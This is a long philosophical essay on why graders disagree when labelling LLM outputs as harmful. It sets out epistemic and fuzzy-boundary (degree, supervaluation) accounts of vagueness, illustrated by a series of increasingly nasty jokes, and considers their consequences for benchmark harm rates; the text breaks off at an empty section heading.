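# Borderline Cases in Harmfulness Labelling: Unknown Sharp Boundary or Fuzzy Boundary, and What Grader Disagreement Shows

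## What graders label, and why "harmful" has borderline cases

A safety evaluation of a language model estimates how often the model produces harmful output. Evaluators send the model a large set of prompts and ask graders to label each output harmful or not harmful. Graders can be people, language models or classifiers. Much of the literature calls the automated graders LLM judges.

Graders can label most outputs easily, but they disagree about some even after everyone has read the policy and learned the relevant facts. An output is a borderline case if competent, informed graders neither clearly count it as harmful nor clearly count it as not harmful. Philosophers have argued about such cases since about 400 BC, usually with heaps of sand as the example, and their disagreement matters for evaluation. If "harmful" has a sharp boundary that graders cannot locate, one side is mistaken whenever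 graders split, but if it has no sharp boundary, there are some splits in which neither side is mistaken.

### From a prompt to a harm rate

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a convenient example because its developers have documented every stage. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set of 12,000 English prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazard categories such as violent crimes, privacy and self-harm. Every prompt is designed to elicit something the model should not provide. The grader sees the prompt for context but judges only the output, using a written policy rather than personal conviction. Under that policy, a response may describe violent crimes or contain information about them, but it may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" them.

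The grader must then usually pick exactly one label, a format called forced choice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a response set, in which the grader selects every label that seems reasonable. A grader who finds both "yes" and "no" defensible can select both in a response set, but has to pick one under forced choice, and nobody can tell that pick from a confident verdict.

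Next comes aggregation. For AILuminate, three human raters each marked a sampled response as violating or nonviolating, and a simple majority settled the result. Evaluators call a result of this kind the gold label, the single label they treat as correct for the item. MLCommons used its gold labels to tune a group of automated graders, and that group, with people checking a small share of its work, grades the actual benchmark runs. The final score is a percentage:

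harm rate = (outputs with the label "harmful" ÷ all outputs) × 100%

Other benchmarks have the same structure but differ in detail. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate checklist for every prompt and defines its "unsafe rate" as the share of responses that trigger at least one checklist item without falling under an exemption.

This procedure can fail to record that an output was borderline. Graders for AILuminate should flag a borderline response for further review if they cannot decide how to label it, but the labels used for tuning had only two values, and a vote of two to one yields the same gold label as a vote of three to nil. The classification of a few borderline responses could decide whether a system gets AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", which requires a harm rate of no more than 0.1%. With one response to each of 12,000 prompts, that allows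 twelve violating responses.

### The joke series

Suppose a user asks a model for a team-chat joke about Martin, a colleague who is often late, and imagine 21 versions of the output, numbered 0 to 20. Joke 0 is friendly teasing about how the team has started telling Martin that meetings begin at half past eight. Each later version changes a single phrase from the one before, making the joke slightly nastier. By the middle of the series, the joke is about Martin's competence as much as his timekeeping. Joke 20 is plain cruelty, a call to the whole team to treat him as worthless.

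The graders need a policy. AILuminate's hate category allows responses that demean people on any basis other than their sensitive personal characteristics, so even a vicious joke about lateness does not count as hate. The harassment category in Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to the adjustable content filters for its Gemini models, is a better fit. It covers abusive or threatening content and "content intended to bully, torment, or ridicule". Joke 20 falls within that wording on any reading. Nearly everyone would say joke 0 does not, although a strict reader could point out that teasing is a very mild form of ridicule.

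Three statements about the series all look true:

1. Joke 0 is not harmful.
2. For every n from 0 to 19, if joke n is not harmful, then joke n + 1 is not harmful either.
3. Joke 20 is harmful.

The statements cannot all be true, though the second is attractive because it is hard to believe that swapping one phrase, say "hopeless" for "useless", could make an acceptable joke harmful. Statement 1 and one application of statement 2 imply that joke 1 is not harmful. A second application implies that joke 2 is not harmful, and twenty applications imply that joke 20 is not, which contradicts statement 3. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes it to Eubulides of Miletus, who posed it about grains of sand.

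Statement 2 is the obvious one to reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry gives a separate reason, from the logician George Boolos, to reject premises of this form, which is that they also imply absurdities in a single step. Here, statement 2 implies that if joke 0 is acceptable, then joke 20 is too. But in classical logic, if statement 2 is false, then there is some particular n for which joke n is not harmful and joke n + 1 is. That would put a sharp boundary between two jokes that differ by one phrase, and hardly anyone who thinks about the series believes in such a boundary at first.

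Forced choice and majority voting will still produce a boundary. Suppose three graders each apply a fixed threshold, the point on the scale at or above which they call a joke harmful, and their thresholds are 8, 11 and 14. By majority vote, joke 11 is the first one labelled harmful, and the harm rate for the series is 10 out of 21, or 48%. If a grader with a threshold of 9 replaces the most lenient one, the first joke labelled harmful is joke 9 and the rate rises to 12 out of 21, or 57%, although the jokes haven't changed. The vote locates the middle grader's threshold. That threshold can be at or near the boundary of "harmful" only if such a boundary exists.

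### Vagueness and ambiguity

A word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Tall" is the textbook example, since a man of 180 cm is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again would not settle the question. Vagueness is different from ambiguity, but the two are easy to confuse in grading data because both make graders disagree.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, call an instruction ambiguous if it provides too little information to identify a single interpretation, and vague if it does not make clear where to draw the line. In their example of ambiguity, graders must decide whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory toward a person or a group. An American grader may take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, and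 answer no. A Dutch grader may know the word as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. The two could have the same threshold for "derogatory" and still disagree, because they interpret the sentence differently.

One extra sentence about who William is would end that disagreement. No added sentence would do the same for joke 11, because everybody already reads it the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a similar contrast. Someone who uses an ambiguous word can say which sense she meant and still be speaking literally, but nobody can make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Terminology varies, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible precise meanings are close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), unlike the two meanings of "bat". For an evaluator,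 the useful test is whether graders still disagree once the intended sense is stated.

Sometimes agreeing on what an item means removes only part of the disagreement. Graders who agree that a word is the Dutch slur may still differ over whether this use of it, between friends and with an exclamation mark, is bad enough to count as harmful. Guerdan and colleagues point out that evaluators can't simply drop every unclear item, because many people regard safety and harm as subjective by nature, and a test set without such items would leave out much of what the evaluation is meant to measure.

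### Effects, weighing and threshold

A grader who labels joke 11 harmful has judged what the joke would do, how its different effects weigh against each other, and how much harm is enough to call it harmful, but a reader can't tell any of these judgments from the label alone.

The joke's effect on Martin is a question of fact. He might laugh, or he might take it badly because he received a formal warning about his timekeeping that morning. Graders seldom know such things, so they have to guess, and they will disagree on the label when their guesses differ. Expertise also affects labelling. For the self-harm category, Ghosh and colleagues report a study in which a psychiatry laboratory at Stanford annotated responses, on the grounds that specialists can recognise unacceptable ones that an average annotator may miss. AILuminate's graders assess hazardous content and do not estimate the risk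 of actual harm, but the policy's wording still makes facts about effects relevant, since whether a response "enables" a crime depends on what a reader could do with it.

Investigation can resolve uncertainty about effects, at least in principle. Philosophers call a case that is unclear only relative to some way of finding out a relative borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese, so she calculates his body mass index and consults a chart of weight for height. An absolute borderline case is one that no possible inquiry could settle. Cases that are unclear because a grader doesn't know the effects are relative ones. This is ordinary ignorance on any account of vagueness, and someone who denies that "harmful" has a sharp boundary can accept that there is a fact about whether Martin will dread the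 next meeting. The definition of a borderline case therefore requires informed graders, because the philosophical dispute is about cases that remain unclear once the facts are known.

"Harmful" has borderline cases partly because harm has several dimensions that must be weighed together: how severe it is, how likely it is, and who suffers it. AILuminate follows the OECD in defining risk as a combined function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences, but ordinary usage doesn't supply that function for jokes. Two graders could agree on every effect of a mild jab that two hundred colleagues will read and a cruel one that only Martin will see, yet disagree about which is worse without either misusing the word. Words like "intelligent" similarly leave unsettled which qualities matter and how to combine them.

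The filters in Google's guide act on the probability that content belongs in the unsafe class, which is different from the chance that somebody gets hurt, and they don't act on the severity of the harm. Probability and severity can rank the same content differently. The guide suggests that "The robot punched me" might score higher on probability, while a reader might find "The robot slashed me up" more severe. The joke series deliberately keeps this problem small by making each version at least as nasty as the one before it in every respect, which is rarely true of real outputs.

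Even if graders knew the effects of all 21 jokes and agreed on how to weigh them, so that the jokes sat in order on a single scale, they would still have to say where "harmful" starts. The heap paradox arises at this threshold.

A more detailed policy reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues found that one automated grader matched human gold labels on 87.29% of 236 responses with a generic safety prompt and on 95.34% with a checklist for the specific prompt. But the checklists contain vague terms of their own. In one published case, about inhaling gas from cream canisters, a response counted as unsafe partly because it described the pleasant sensations with insufficient warning of the risks. The word "insufficient" creates a new series of cases, from a response with no warning to one with a page of them. A rule can be made completely precise, as in Guerdan and colleagues'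 imagined rule that a comment is derogatory if and only if it contains a word from a fixed list. Every comment then has a determinate label, but if the list is poor, the labels are little guide to what is derogatory.

### Two accounts, and what an evaluator would do with each

On the epistemic account, every joke in the series is either harmful or not harmful, so substituting one particular phrase turns an acceptable joke into a harmful one. Graders cannot know which phrase does this, because knowledge requires a margin for error that judgements very close to the boundary lack.

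On a fuzzy-boundary account, no joke in the series is the first harmful one, and there is no settled yes-or-no answer to whether some jokes in the middle are harmful. On some versions of this account, several places to draw the line fit the meaning of "harmful" equally well. On others, "joke 11 is harmful" is true to a degree.

An evaluator who accepts the epistemic account has good reason to keep one gold label per output, as an estimate of an unknown fact. If informed graders disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so it makes sense to model their errors and put an interval around the harm rate. Ghosh and colleagues do something like this for automated graders. They derive upper and lower limits for a model's score from the rates at which the graders wrongly pass or wrongly fail a response. This calculation depends on each response having a correct label.

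If the boundary is fuzzy, that assumption is false for part of the test set. The evaluator would do better to let graders select more than one label and to report how the harm rate varies across the thresholds the policy permits. If the policy permits any threshold from 8 to 14, 7 of the 21 jokes (33%) are harmful at every permitted threshold, and 13 (62%) are harmful at one or more.

Some existing tools make this kind of reporting easy. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes an automated grader with a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, which users can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises both missed harms and false alarms, the largest version scores 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode against the gold labels of ToxicChat, a public set of prompts. On another set, Aegis, it scores 76.0 in loose mode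 and 91.4 in strict mode. The people who made the two sets evidently drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. This is weak evidence for fuzzy boundaries, because the sets may rest on different policies and the "controversial" label covers outputs whose harmfulness depends on context as well as those whose classification varies between applications.

Someone who holds the epistemic account could also publish both figures for the joke series, 33% and 62%, as limits around a single true rate that nobody can know. On a fuzzy-boundary account, no figure between them is more correct than the others, and an evaluator who reports only 48% has made a choice that the policy left open.

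## The epistemic account

The modern form of the epistemic account comes from the philosophers Timothy Williamson, whose book *Vagueness* appeared in 1994, and Roy Sorensen. Both hold that every statement made with a vague word is either true or false, and that classical logic applies to it unchanged. They therefore reject statement 2 in the joke series and accept a sharp boundary at one of the twenty steps, though nobody can say which. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson describes borderline cases as cases of unavoidable ignorance with a special source.

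The view can explain why no step seems to be the boundary. A grader who thought the boundary equally likely to be at any of the twenty steps would be 95% sure that it was not at any particular one. She contradicts herself only if she treats each 95% as certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about bets. Someone who bet against every step would be certain to lose one bet, and the bookmaker could demand payment without knowing which bet it was.

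Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, opposes the view but credits it with a useful correction. When people apply vague words, we observe hesitation and disagreement that persist after all the evidence is in. The claim that the word's meaning is unsettled is one theory of why this happens, and ignorance of a sharp boundary is a rival theory. A split vote on joke 11 is compatible with both. Wright says that epistemicists, the defenders of the account, must make it credible that the boundary exists and explain why we can't find it.

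### Why there should be a boundary

Williamson's main argument starts from two principles about truth, which Domosławski (2022), in *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes*, states roughly like this:

1. If an utterance says that P, it is true if and only if P.
2. If an utterance says that P, it is false if and only if not P.

Suppose a grader says that joke 11 is harmful. By the classical law of excluded middle, joke 11 is either harmful or not harmful. If it is harmful, what she said is true by the first principle, and if it isn't, what she said is false by the second. The same reasoning applies to every joke in the series. Since "this joke is harmful" is false of joke 0 and true of joke 20, it must change from false to true somewhere in between.

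Wright considers the argument in reverse. An opponent who says that "joke 11 is harmful" is neither true nor false seems forced to conclude that joke 11 is not harmful and that it is not not harmful, which is a contradiction. Wright avoids this by weakening the link between a statement and the claim that it is true. If joke 11 has no settled status, then "joke 11 is harmful" lacks a truth value, while "it is true that joke 11 is harmful" is false. The opponent can accept that if either statement is true, the other is too, but deny that their truth values always match. She then cannot infer "joke 11 is not harmful" from "it is not true that joke 11 is harmful", so the contradiction does not arise.

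Williamson's argument shows that rejecting the boundary means giving up classical logic, and people can disagree about whether to do that. Epistemicists refuse because classical logic is simple, strong and successful in mathematics. Domosławski reports the obvious objection that mathematicians define their terms precisely and so never test their logic on vague ones. He also gives the epistemicist's response that people constantly apply mathematics to vague terms, as they do when they calculate a harm rate.

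Sorensen argues from the size of the steps. Changing twenty phrases at once can plainly turn an acceptable joke into a harmful one, but his opponent seems committed to saying that changing a single phrase never can. In that case, there is a smallest number of phrases that can make the difference, and this number is itself a sharp boundary. Wright strengthens the argument so that the opponent's position contradicts itself. Changing n phrases is the same as changing n − 1 phrases and then one more, so if one phrase never matters, twenty don't matter either. But Wright doesn't think the argument proves that the boundary exists. People who reject sharp boundaries need not claim that a single phrase never matters. Supervaluationism and degree theories, two kinds of fuzzy-boundary account, both offer reasons to reject statement 2 without accepting a hidden line.

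Another of Williamson's arguments is close to grading practice. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, gives a simplified version about heaps, which can be adapted to jokes. Suppose a panel of omniscient, cooperative graders are each told to say "harmful" if and only if the joke in front of them is harmful. If they all follow the instruction, they must all switch to "harmful" at the same joke, which seems to reveal a hidden boundary. Dorr answers that if joke 11 has no settled status, it is also unsettled whether a grader who calls it harmful has followed the instruction. In that case, we have no reason to expect omniscient graders to react alike.

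### Why nobody can find it

Williamson's explanation of our ignorance rests on a general idea about knowledge, which is that a person who is right by luck doesn't know. Two jokes that differ by one phrase are so alike that a grader cannot reliably tell a harmful one from an acceptable one. She can therefore know the status of a joke only if its neighbours share that status. For the joke series, this gives two margin-for-error principles:

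- A grader knows that joke n is harmful only if joke n − 1 is harmful too.
- A grader knows that joke n is not harmful only if joke n + 1 is not harmful either.

Suppose that joke 11 is the first harmful one. Nobody can know that joke 11 is harmful or that joke 10 is not, because each is next to a joke on the other side of the boundary. A grader would need to know both to know where the boundary lies, and the same problem would arise wherever the boundary fell.

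One phrase is probably too narrow a margin for real graders. Suppose the margin is three phrases. For a grader to know that joke n is harmful, joke n − 3 must also be harmful. Jokes 8, 9 and 10 are then acceptable and jokes 11, 12 and 13 are harmful, but no one can know this about any of them. The borderline cases are jokes 8 to 13.

The edges of this region cannot be known either. A grader may know that joke 14 is harmful but be unable to know that she knows it. Knowing that she knows also requires a margin for error, and that margin includes joke 11, three phrases back, which nobody can know to be harmful. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and Williamson's (1997) *Précis of 'Vagueness'* presents it as a prediction of his explanation.

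The principles also help to explain why statement 2 is so tempting. They imply that if a grader knows that joke n is not harmful, then joke n + 1 is not harmful. This sounds very similar to statement 2, but it doesn't lead to the paradox. Reaching the same conclusion about joke n + 2 would require a grader to know that joke n + 1 is not harmful, and the principles don't imply that any grader knows this.

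Dorr points out a gap in the explanation so far. A margin for error normally guards against the possibility that the world might easily have been different. But the wording of joke 11 is fixed, and if the joke is harmful in those circumstances, it could not have failed to be harmful in them. So someone who believes such a truth seems to be in no danger of error.

Williamson replies that "harmful" could easily have meant something slightly different. Its meaning depends on how a whole community uses it, and small differences in usage make small differences in meaning. Usage could have differed if, for example, a few moderators had let some nasty remarks through last year. Nobody notices these differences in meaning, because nobody has access to all the facts about usage or knows how those facts determine meaning. Williamson compares the boundary's unpredictability to that of long-range weather,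 where small causes can have large effects.

Williamson's example is "bald". If people had used the word slightly differently, it would have expressed a slightly more demanding property, which he writes "bald*", and a man could be bald without being bald*. Now suppose a grader correctly says that joke 11 is harmful. If usage had been a little more lenient, the line would have fallen at joke 12. Her actual label is correct by luck, because she would still have said the same thing with the same confidence, and she would have been wrong.

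If slightly different usage could have put the first harmful joke anywhere from 8 to 14, then "not harmful" is safe from error for jokes 0 to 7, and "harmful" is safe for jokes 14 to 20. We then cannot know whether jokes 8 to 13 are harmful, and these are the same six jokes as with a margin of three phrases. They are also the jokes whose label varies under a policy that permits any threshold from 8 to 14, so an epistemicist and a defender of fuzzy boundaries can agree on exactly which jokes are borderline.

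Williamson's explanation has critics, including some who work within the epistemicist framework. Magidor, in *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness*, notes that she and Stephen Kearns have argued elsewhere that it relies on an inadequate principle about safety from error. Machina and Deutsch (2002), in *Vagueness, Ignorance, and Margins for Error*, argue that some forms of vagueness don't fit Williamson's model of inexact knowledge. Sorensen instead explains the ignorance by arguing that nothing in the world makes a borderline statement true or false, so an investigator has nothing to find. The boundary could exist even if Williamson were wrong about why it is hidden, but an evaluator who rejects both explanations needs some other reason to think that graders can't find it.

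### Three boundaries an evaluator might have in mind

An evaluator who says that joke 11 has a right label we don't know could mean several things. She may mean, as Williamson and Sorensen do, that the meaning of "harmful" sets a boundary that no inquiry will reveal. On this view, a psychiatrist can still tell the other graders what effects a joke is likely to have, but once they all know the effects, she is no better placed than anyone else to say whether those effects amount to harm.

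Adding graders doesn't help either, because they all speak the same language and would all miss the same shift in its meaning. A larger panel gives a steadier estimate of where graders put their thresholds, but we can use that estimate to locate the boundary only if we know how the thresholds relate to it. The same caution applies to latent-class models, which infer a hidden true label from the pattern of graders' votes.

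Alternatively, the evaluator may think that outcomes or moral facts fix the boundary. Suppose she holds that a joke is harmful if and only if it would leave its target distressed for more than a day. Joke 11 is then a relative borderline case, and evidence about how people react to such jokes could settle it. Some questions that look hopeless have answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of where a snake's tail begins, which one can find by tracing the rib cage to its end. It also mentions murder inquiries that stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints.

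A moral boundary could be discoverable too, if careful argument can reveal moral facts. But such a boundary fits badly with Williamson's explanation. If moral facts fix the line, a few lenient moderators could not have moved it, so the argument from shifting usage gives no reason to think it is hidden. Domosławski devotes a chapter to moral words because they pose a particularly difficult problem for epistemicists. In the Moral Twin Earth thought experiments, people who apply "wrong" by different standards from ours still seem to disagree with us. Yet a theory that ties meaning closely to usage suggests that they are talking about something else.

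Finally, the evaluator may mean a boundary that the policy's author set. "Harmful" then means "in violation of this policy", and graders can consult the author or the record of earlier rulings. If the author has already ruled that mocking a colleague's competence counts as ridicule, a grader who asks will learn the right label. If the author has never considered the question, asking produces a new ruling, and there was no right label before that. A ruling cannot settle what the ordinary word means, just as a speaker's intention cannot fix the meaning of "child". If the author prohibits joke 11, the joke violates the policy, but whether it is harmful in the ordinary sense remains open.

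Expert review and consultation are sensible ways to look for the right label if outcomes, moral facts or an author's rulings fix the boundary. On Williamson's and Sorensen's version, they can remove ordinary ignorance but give no further help in finding the label. An evaluator who sends borderline outputs to a senior reviewer and records the answer as the gold label either assumes that the boundary can be discovered or simply needs a decision.

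### Could usage fix so exact a line?

Many philosophers find it incredible that loose human habits could fix a sharp boundary between two jokes that differ by one phrase. They concede that this is logically possible but think it would be a miracle.

Epistemicists reply that this exaggerates how much of a word's meaning people decide on. Some boundaries may be more natural than others, and usage need only come close to one of them. If usage favours neither verdict, Williamson treats falsehood as the default, so "joke 11 is harmful" would be false. Dorr asks whether there could be cases where no default breaks the tie, and safety policies may provide one. Suppose a policy defines both "safe" and "unsafe", and usage favours neither for joke 11. The default makes "joke 11 is safe" and "joke 11 is unsafe" both false, although every output is supposed to be one or the other. Somebody has to choose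 which word is basic to get a verdict, and the verdict depends on that choice.

Wright objects that the epistemic account misdescribes disagreement. He thinks it is essential to vagueness that competent judges may disagree about a borderline case and both be entitled to their verdicts. If such disagreement were never permissible, one verdict would be mandatory in every case, and the boundary would be sharp. On his view, when two trained graders disagree about joke 11, neither has made a mistake, and the joke's status is compatible with either verdict. This also counts against a theory on which it is neither true nor false that joke 11 is harmful, because both graders would then be wrong.

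An epistemicist can answer that a grader can be wrong without being at fault. Williamson (1996), in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, argues that understanding what we say does not show us whether it is true. Both graders may understand "harmful" perfectly and judge as well as anyone could, even though one of them is wrong. In *What makes it a heap?* (1996), Williamson argues that much of the resistance to this view comes from the idea that anyone who knew all the truths in some suitable language could work out the rest. Epistemicists deny that a complete description of joke 11 and its effects would let us work out whether it is harmful.

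Some everyday behaviour supports the epistemic account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a professor who spells "judgment" that way and isn't troubled to learn that "judgement" is also permissible. But if he calls Martha a woman and then learns that she is younger than she looks, and so a borderline case, he loses confidence and hedges. If both verdicts about Martha were permissible, he would have no reason to hedge.

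MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, develops the objection into an argument with two premises. The first is that a speaker who asserts something intends her hearers to recognise what she is asking them to accept. The second is that the standard for a word like "large" varies between conversations, even when people are talking about the same things. MacFarlane imagines eleven apples on a table, ranging from 52 mm to 92 mm across. A speaker can correctly ask for "the large apple", counting only the biggest as large, or for "a few of the large apples", counting several.

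If "large" has an exact threshold on a given occasion, something about the occasion must set it. The speaker's intention can't, because she has no exact figure in mind. Nor can she mean "whatever threshold governs this conversation", because that would tell her hearers no more than saying "that's a nice one" without indicating any object. MacFarlane concludes that there is no threshold, only the constraints the speakers have accepted so far.

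MacFarlane proposes that we treat these constraints as part of a shared plan for using the word. Suppose graders at a training session agree that joke 14 is harmful and joke 7 is not. Their plan leaves jokes 8 to 13 open. If they later settle on joke 11 as the first harmful one, they have decided where to draw the line rather than discovered where it already was. MacFarlane finds support in how people talk. They naturally say "we could count it as large" about a borderline apple whose size they know, and "it might be as large as that baseball" when they are unsure of the size. This evidence counts against the example of Martha, and both rest on judgements about imagined conversations. Williamson co-authored an experiment in 1999 on how people classify borderline cases.

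MacFarlane grants that his first premise alone is compatible with the epistemic account. We understand "the Willis Tower is taller than the Empire State Building" without knowing either building's height. We could similarly understand "George is tall" as saying that his height exceeds the threshold for tallness, whatever that is. His argument is therefore weaker where the standard stays the same across occasions, and evaluators write policies partly to keep it the same. An epistemicist could say that the policy's wording, examples and past rulings together fix one threshold for all graders. But if the policy writer never considered the choice between jokes 10 and 11, the writer's intentions don't set that threshold, and the epistemicist still has to explain what does.

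MacFarlane takes a further objection from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer. If our doubts about borderline cases are ordinary uncertainty, they should follow the rules of probability. Suppose an output is borderline on four independent criteria and has a 50% chance of meeting each. Its chance of meeting all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so a grader should be fairly confident that it does not meet them all. Schiffer observes that people are about as torn over the combination as over each part. If he is right, borderline doubt does not behave like uncertainty about a hidden fact. However, his alternative to ordinary probability also has difficulties when people combine vague conditions with precise ones.

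MacFarlane also concedes to epistemicists that a theory can give up the claim that every statement is true or false and still have hidden boundaries. Suppose jokes 8 to 13 are neither harmful nor not harmful. Then joke 7 is the last for which "not harmful" is true, joke 14 is the first for which "harmful" is true, and nobody can say why the lines fall there. If truth comes in degrees, some joke must still be the first that is harmful to degree 1. Domosławski makes the same point against supervaluationists, who hold that usage permits a range of lines. On their view, usage must be exact enough to separate the permitted lines from the others.

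If it is incredible that usage sets one sharp boundary in the joke series, it is at least as incredible that it sets two, one at each end of the borderline cases. An evaluator who replaces a single threshold with a permitted range of 8 to 14, for example, still has to explain why the range starts at 8. Any explanation of why we cannot find the two boundaries would also explain why we cannot find the epistemicist's single one. The objection from exactness therefore favours only theories with no hidden boundaries, such as MacFarlane's.

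### Tolerance without a single threshold

The epistemic account also seems to contradict a widely shared intuition that a tiny change cannot make an acceptable joke harmful. Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, argues that epistemicists can keep a version of this intuition. They must reject the principle that no small change ever makes a difference, but they can accept a generic generalisation, which allows exceptions. "Jokes slightly nastier than an acceptable joke are acceptable" can be true despite an exception at the boundary, just as "Dogs bark" is true although some dogs don't. If joke 11 is the first harmful one, nineteen of the twenty steps fit the generalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a similar suggestion of Sorensen's plausible for newcomers to the paradox, but less plausible for logic students whose teacher keeps reminding them that the premise allows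 no exceptions.

Some of Watson's principles are less safe than others. Under one of them, if you are justified in believing that a word fits one thing and that a second thing barely differs from the first, you are justified in believing that the word fits the second thing too. If a grader applied this principle to "not harmful" twenty times, she would be justified in believing that joke 20 is not harmful, provided that she can combine beliefs she is already justified in holding.

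Watson claims, more boldly, that the epistemic account doesn't need a single threshold. He imagines a wall that shades from black to white but consists entirely of minute black and white dots. Every point is black or white, but no line separates all the black points from all the white ones. He thinks the true uses of a vague word are scattered in the same way, because usage fixes meaning and usage in the borderline region is erratic. He uses an imagined jury of ideally competent speakers to illustrate what could make such statements true. A statement is false if the jurors agree that it is false, and otherwise true. Williamson makes falsity the default instead, so the two would label joke 11 differently if usage were evenly divided over it.

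The picture of the wall relies on a dense scale, with further points between any two. The joke series has only 21 items, so at least one pair of neighbours must still differ in whether they are harmful, and scattering can only add more such pairs. Scattering would also allow joke 10 to be harmful and joke 11 not, although joke 11 is at least as nasty in every respect. Watson's case is stronger for words such as "bald", where the arrangement of the hair matters as well as the amount. Scattering is therefore more plausible for real outputs, which differ in several ways at once, than for the joke series.

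## Fuzzy-boundary accounts

In 1907 the French mathematician Émile Borel thought that questions such as whether a given pile of grains is a heap were "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer", as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports. People who think that "harmful" has a fuzzy boundary would say the same about asking a grader whether joke 10 is harmful, but they disagree about what should replace the yes or no. Degree theorists would use a number between 0 and 1. Supervaluationists hold that "joke 10 is harmful" is neither true nor false. Threshold theorists, including Borel, hold that competent speakers can draw the line in different places without error.

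### Degrees of truth

In a degree theory, a statement can be partly true. In the most popular version, its value can be any real number from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Suppose "joke 0 is harmful" has the value 0 and each changed phrase adds 0.05. Then "joke 10 is harmful" has the value 0.5, "joke 20 is harmful" has the value 1, and no single changed phrase takes the series from completely false to completely true.

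The theory also needs rules for combining statements. In the fuzzy logic of the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, the value of "not P" is 1 minus the value of P. "P and Q" takes the lower of the two values, and "P or Q" takes the higher. Under a common rule, the value of "if P, then Q" is 1 minus any drop in value from P to Q. "Joke 10 is not harmful" has a value of 0.5 and "joke 11 is not harmful" has a value of 0.45, so "if joke 10 is not harmful, then joke 11 is not harmful" has a value of 0.95. The other nineteen steps have the same value.

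These rules explain why the paradox is persuasive. A general claim is only as true as its least true instance, so statement 2, that one more phrase never makes an acceptable joke harmful, has the value 0.95. People accept it because it is nearly true. But each step loses 0.05, so twenty steps lead from a completely true premise to a completely false conclusion.

A degree of truth of 0.5 is different from a probability of 0.5. Consider the statement "joke 10 is harmful and joke 10 is not harmful". Under the minimum rule, if each half is true to degree 0.5, so is the whole statement. But the statement has a probability of 0 even when each half has a probability of 0.5, because the halves cannot both be true. A probability between 0 and 1 reflects incomplete evidence, so someone who knew everything would assign only 0 or 1, whereas a degree of truth between 0 and 1 is supposed to remain when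 the evidence is complete.

Some degree theorists may welcome a half-true contradiction, since people in experiments sometimes accept that a borderline man is "tall and not tall". Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) raises a more general problem. Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" is as unsettled as "the blob is pink", because it only repeats it. But the halves of both statements are all equally unsettled, so a rule that considers only the status of the halves must give both statements the same status, and cannot be right about both.

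Replacing the minimum rule doesn't help, because a rule that gave "joke 10 is harmful and joke 10 is not harmful" the value 0 would also have to give 0 to "joke 10 is harmful and joke 10 is harmful". Both combine 0.5 with 0.5. The problem shows even more clearly with "joke 10 is harmful and joke 11 is not", which the minimum rule gives 0.45. That should be simply false, since joke 11 is at least as nasty as joke 10 in every respect.

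Hedged statements also cause trouble. Suppose "the harm is moderate" and "the harm is severe" are each true of an output to degree 0.5. A grader who would not assert either one might confidently say that the harm is moderate or severe. The rule for "or" gives this hedged statement a degree of only 0.5, so a higher degree of truth cannot explain her greater confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that epistemicists can easily explain this confidence, because adding alternatives raises the probability of being right.

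### True on every permitted threshold

Fine regards vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. He illustrates this by inventing a word, "nice", with two rules: a number is nice if it is greater than 15, and not nice if it is less than 13. The rules don't cover 13, 14 or 15, and we couldn't find out whether those numbers are nice by doing more arithmetic. We could complete the definition in several ways without changing how the rules classify any other number.

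On Fine's theory, known as supervaluationism, a statement is true if it is true on every permitted way of making its words completely precise, false if it is false on every such way, and otherwise neither. Suppose the permitted thresholds for "harmful" run from 8 to 14. Joke 10 is harmful if the threshold is 10 or lower and not harmful if it is 11 or higher, so "joke 10 is harmful" is neither true nor false.

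Combined statements now get the truth values Fine wants. "Joke 10 is harmful or it is not" is true, because it is true on all seven thresholds, and "joke 10 is harmful and it is not" is false on all seven. "Joke 10 is harmful and joke 11 is not" is also false on all seven, since no threshold counts the milder joke 10 as harmful and the nastier joke 11 as not harmful.

Statement 2 is also false, because on every permitted threshold the jokes become harmful at some step. With a threshold of 8, it is the step from joke 7 to joke 8, and with a threshold of 14, it is from joke 13 to joke 14. Since the step varies with the threshold, we can't truly call any particular step the boundary.

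A supervaluationist must agree that the series has a last acceptable joke, since that is true on every threshold, but add that she doesn't mean there is a sharp boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a worry that this is not entirely honest. Fine defends such statements by comparing them with ambiguous ones. If John went to a riverbank but not to a financial bank, "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true in both senses of "bank", although neither half is true in both. The philosopher Michael Tye objects that an ambiguous sentence isn't true until it is disambiguated, even if it would be true on every reading.

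### Thresholds that differ between speakers

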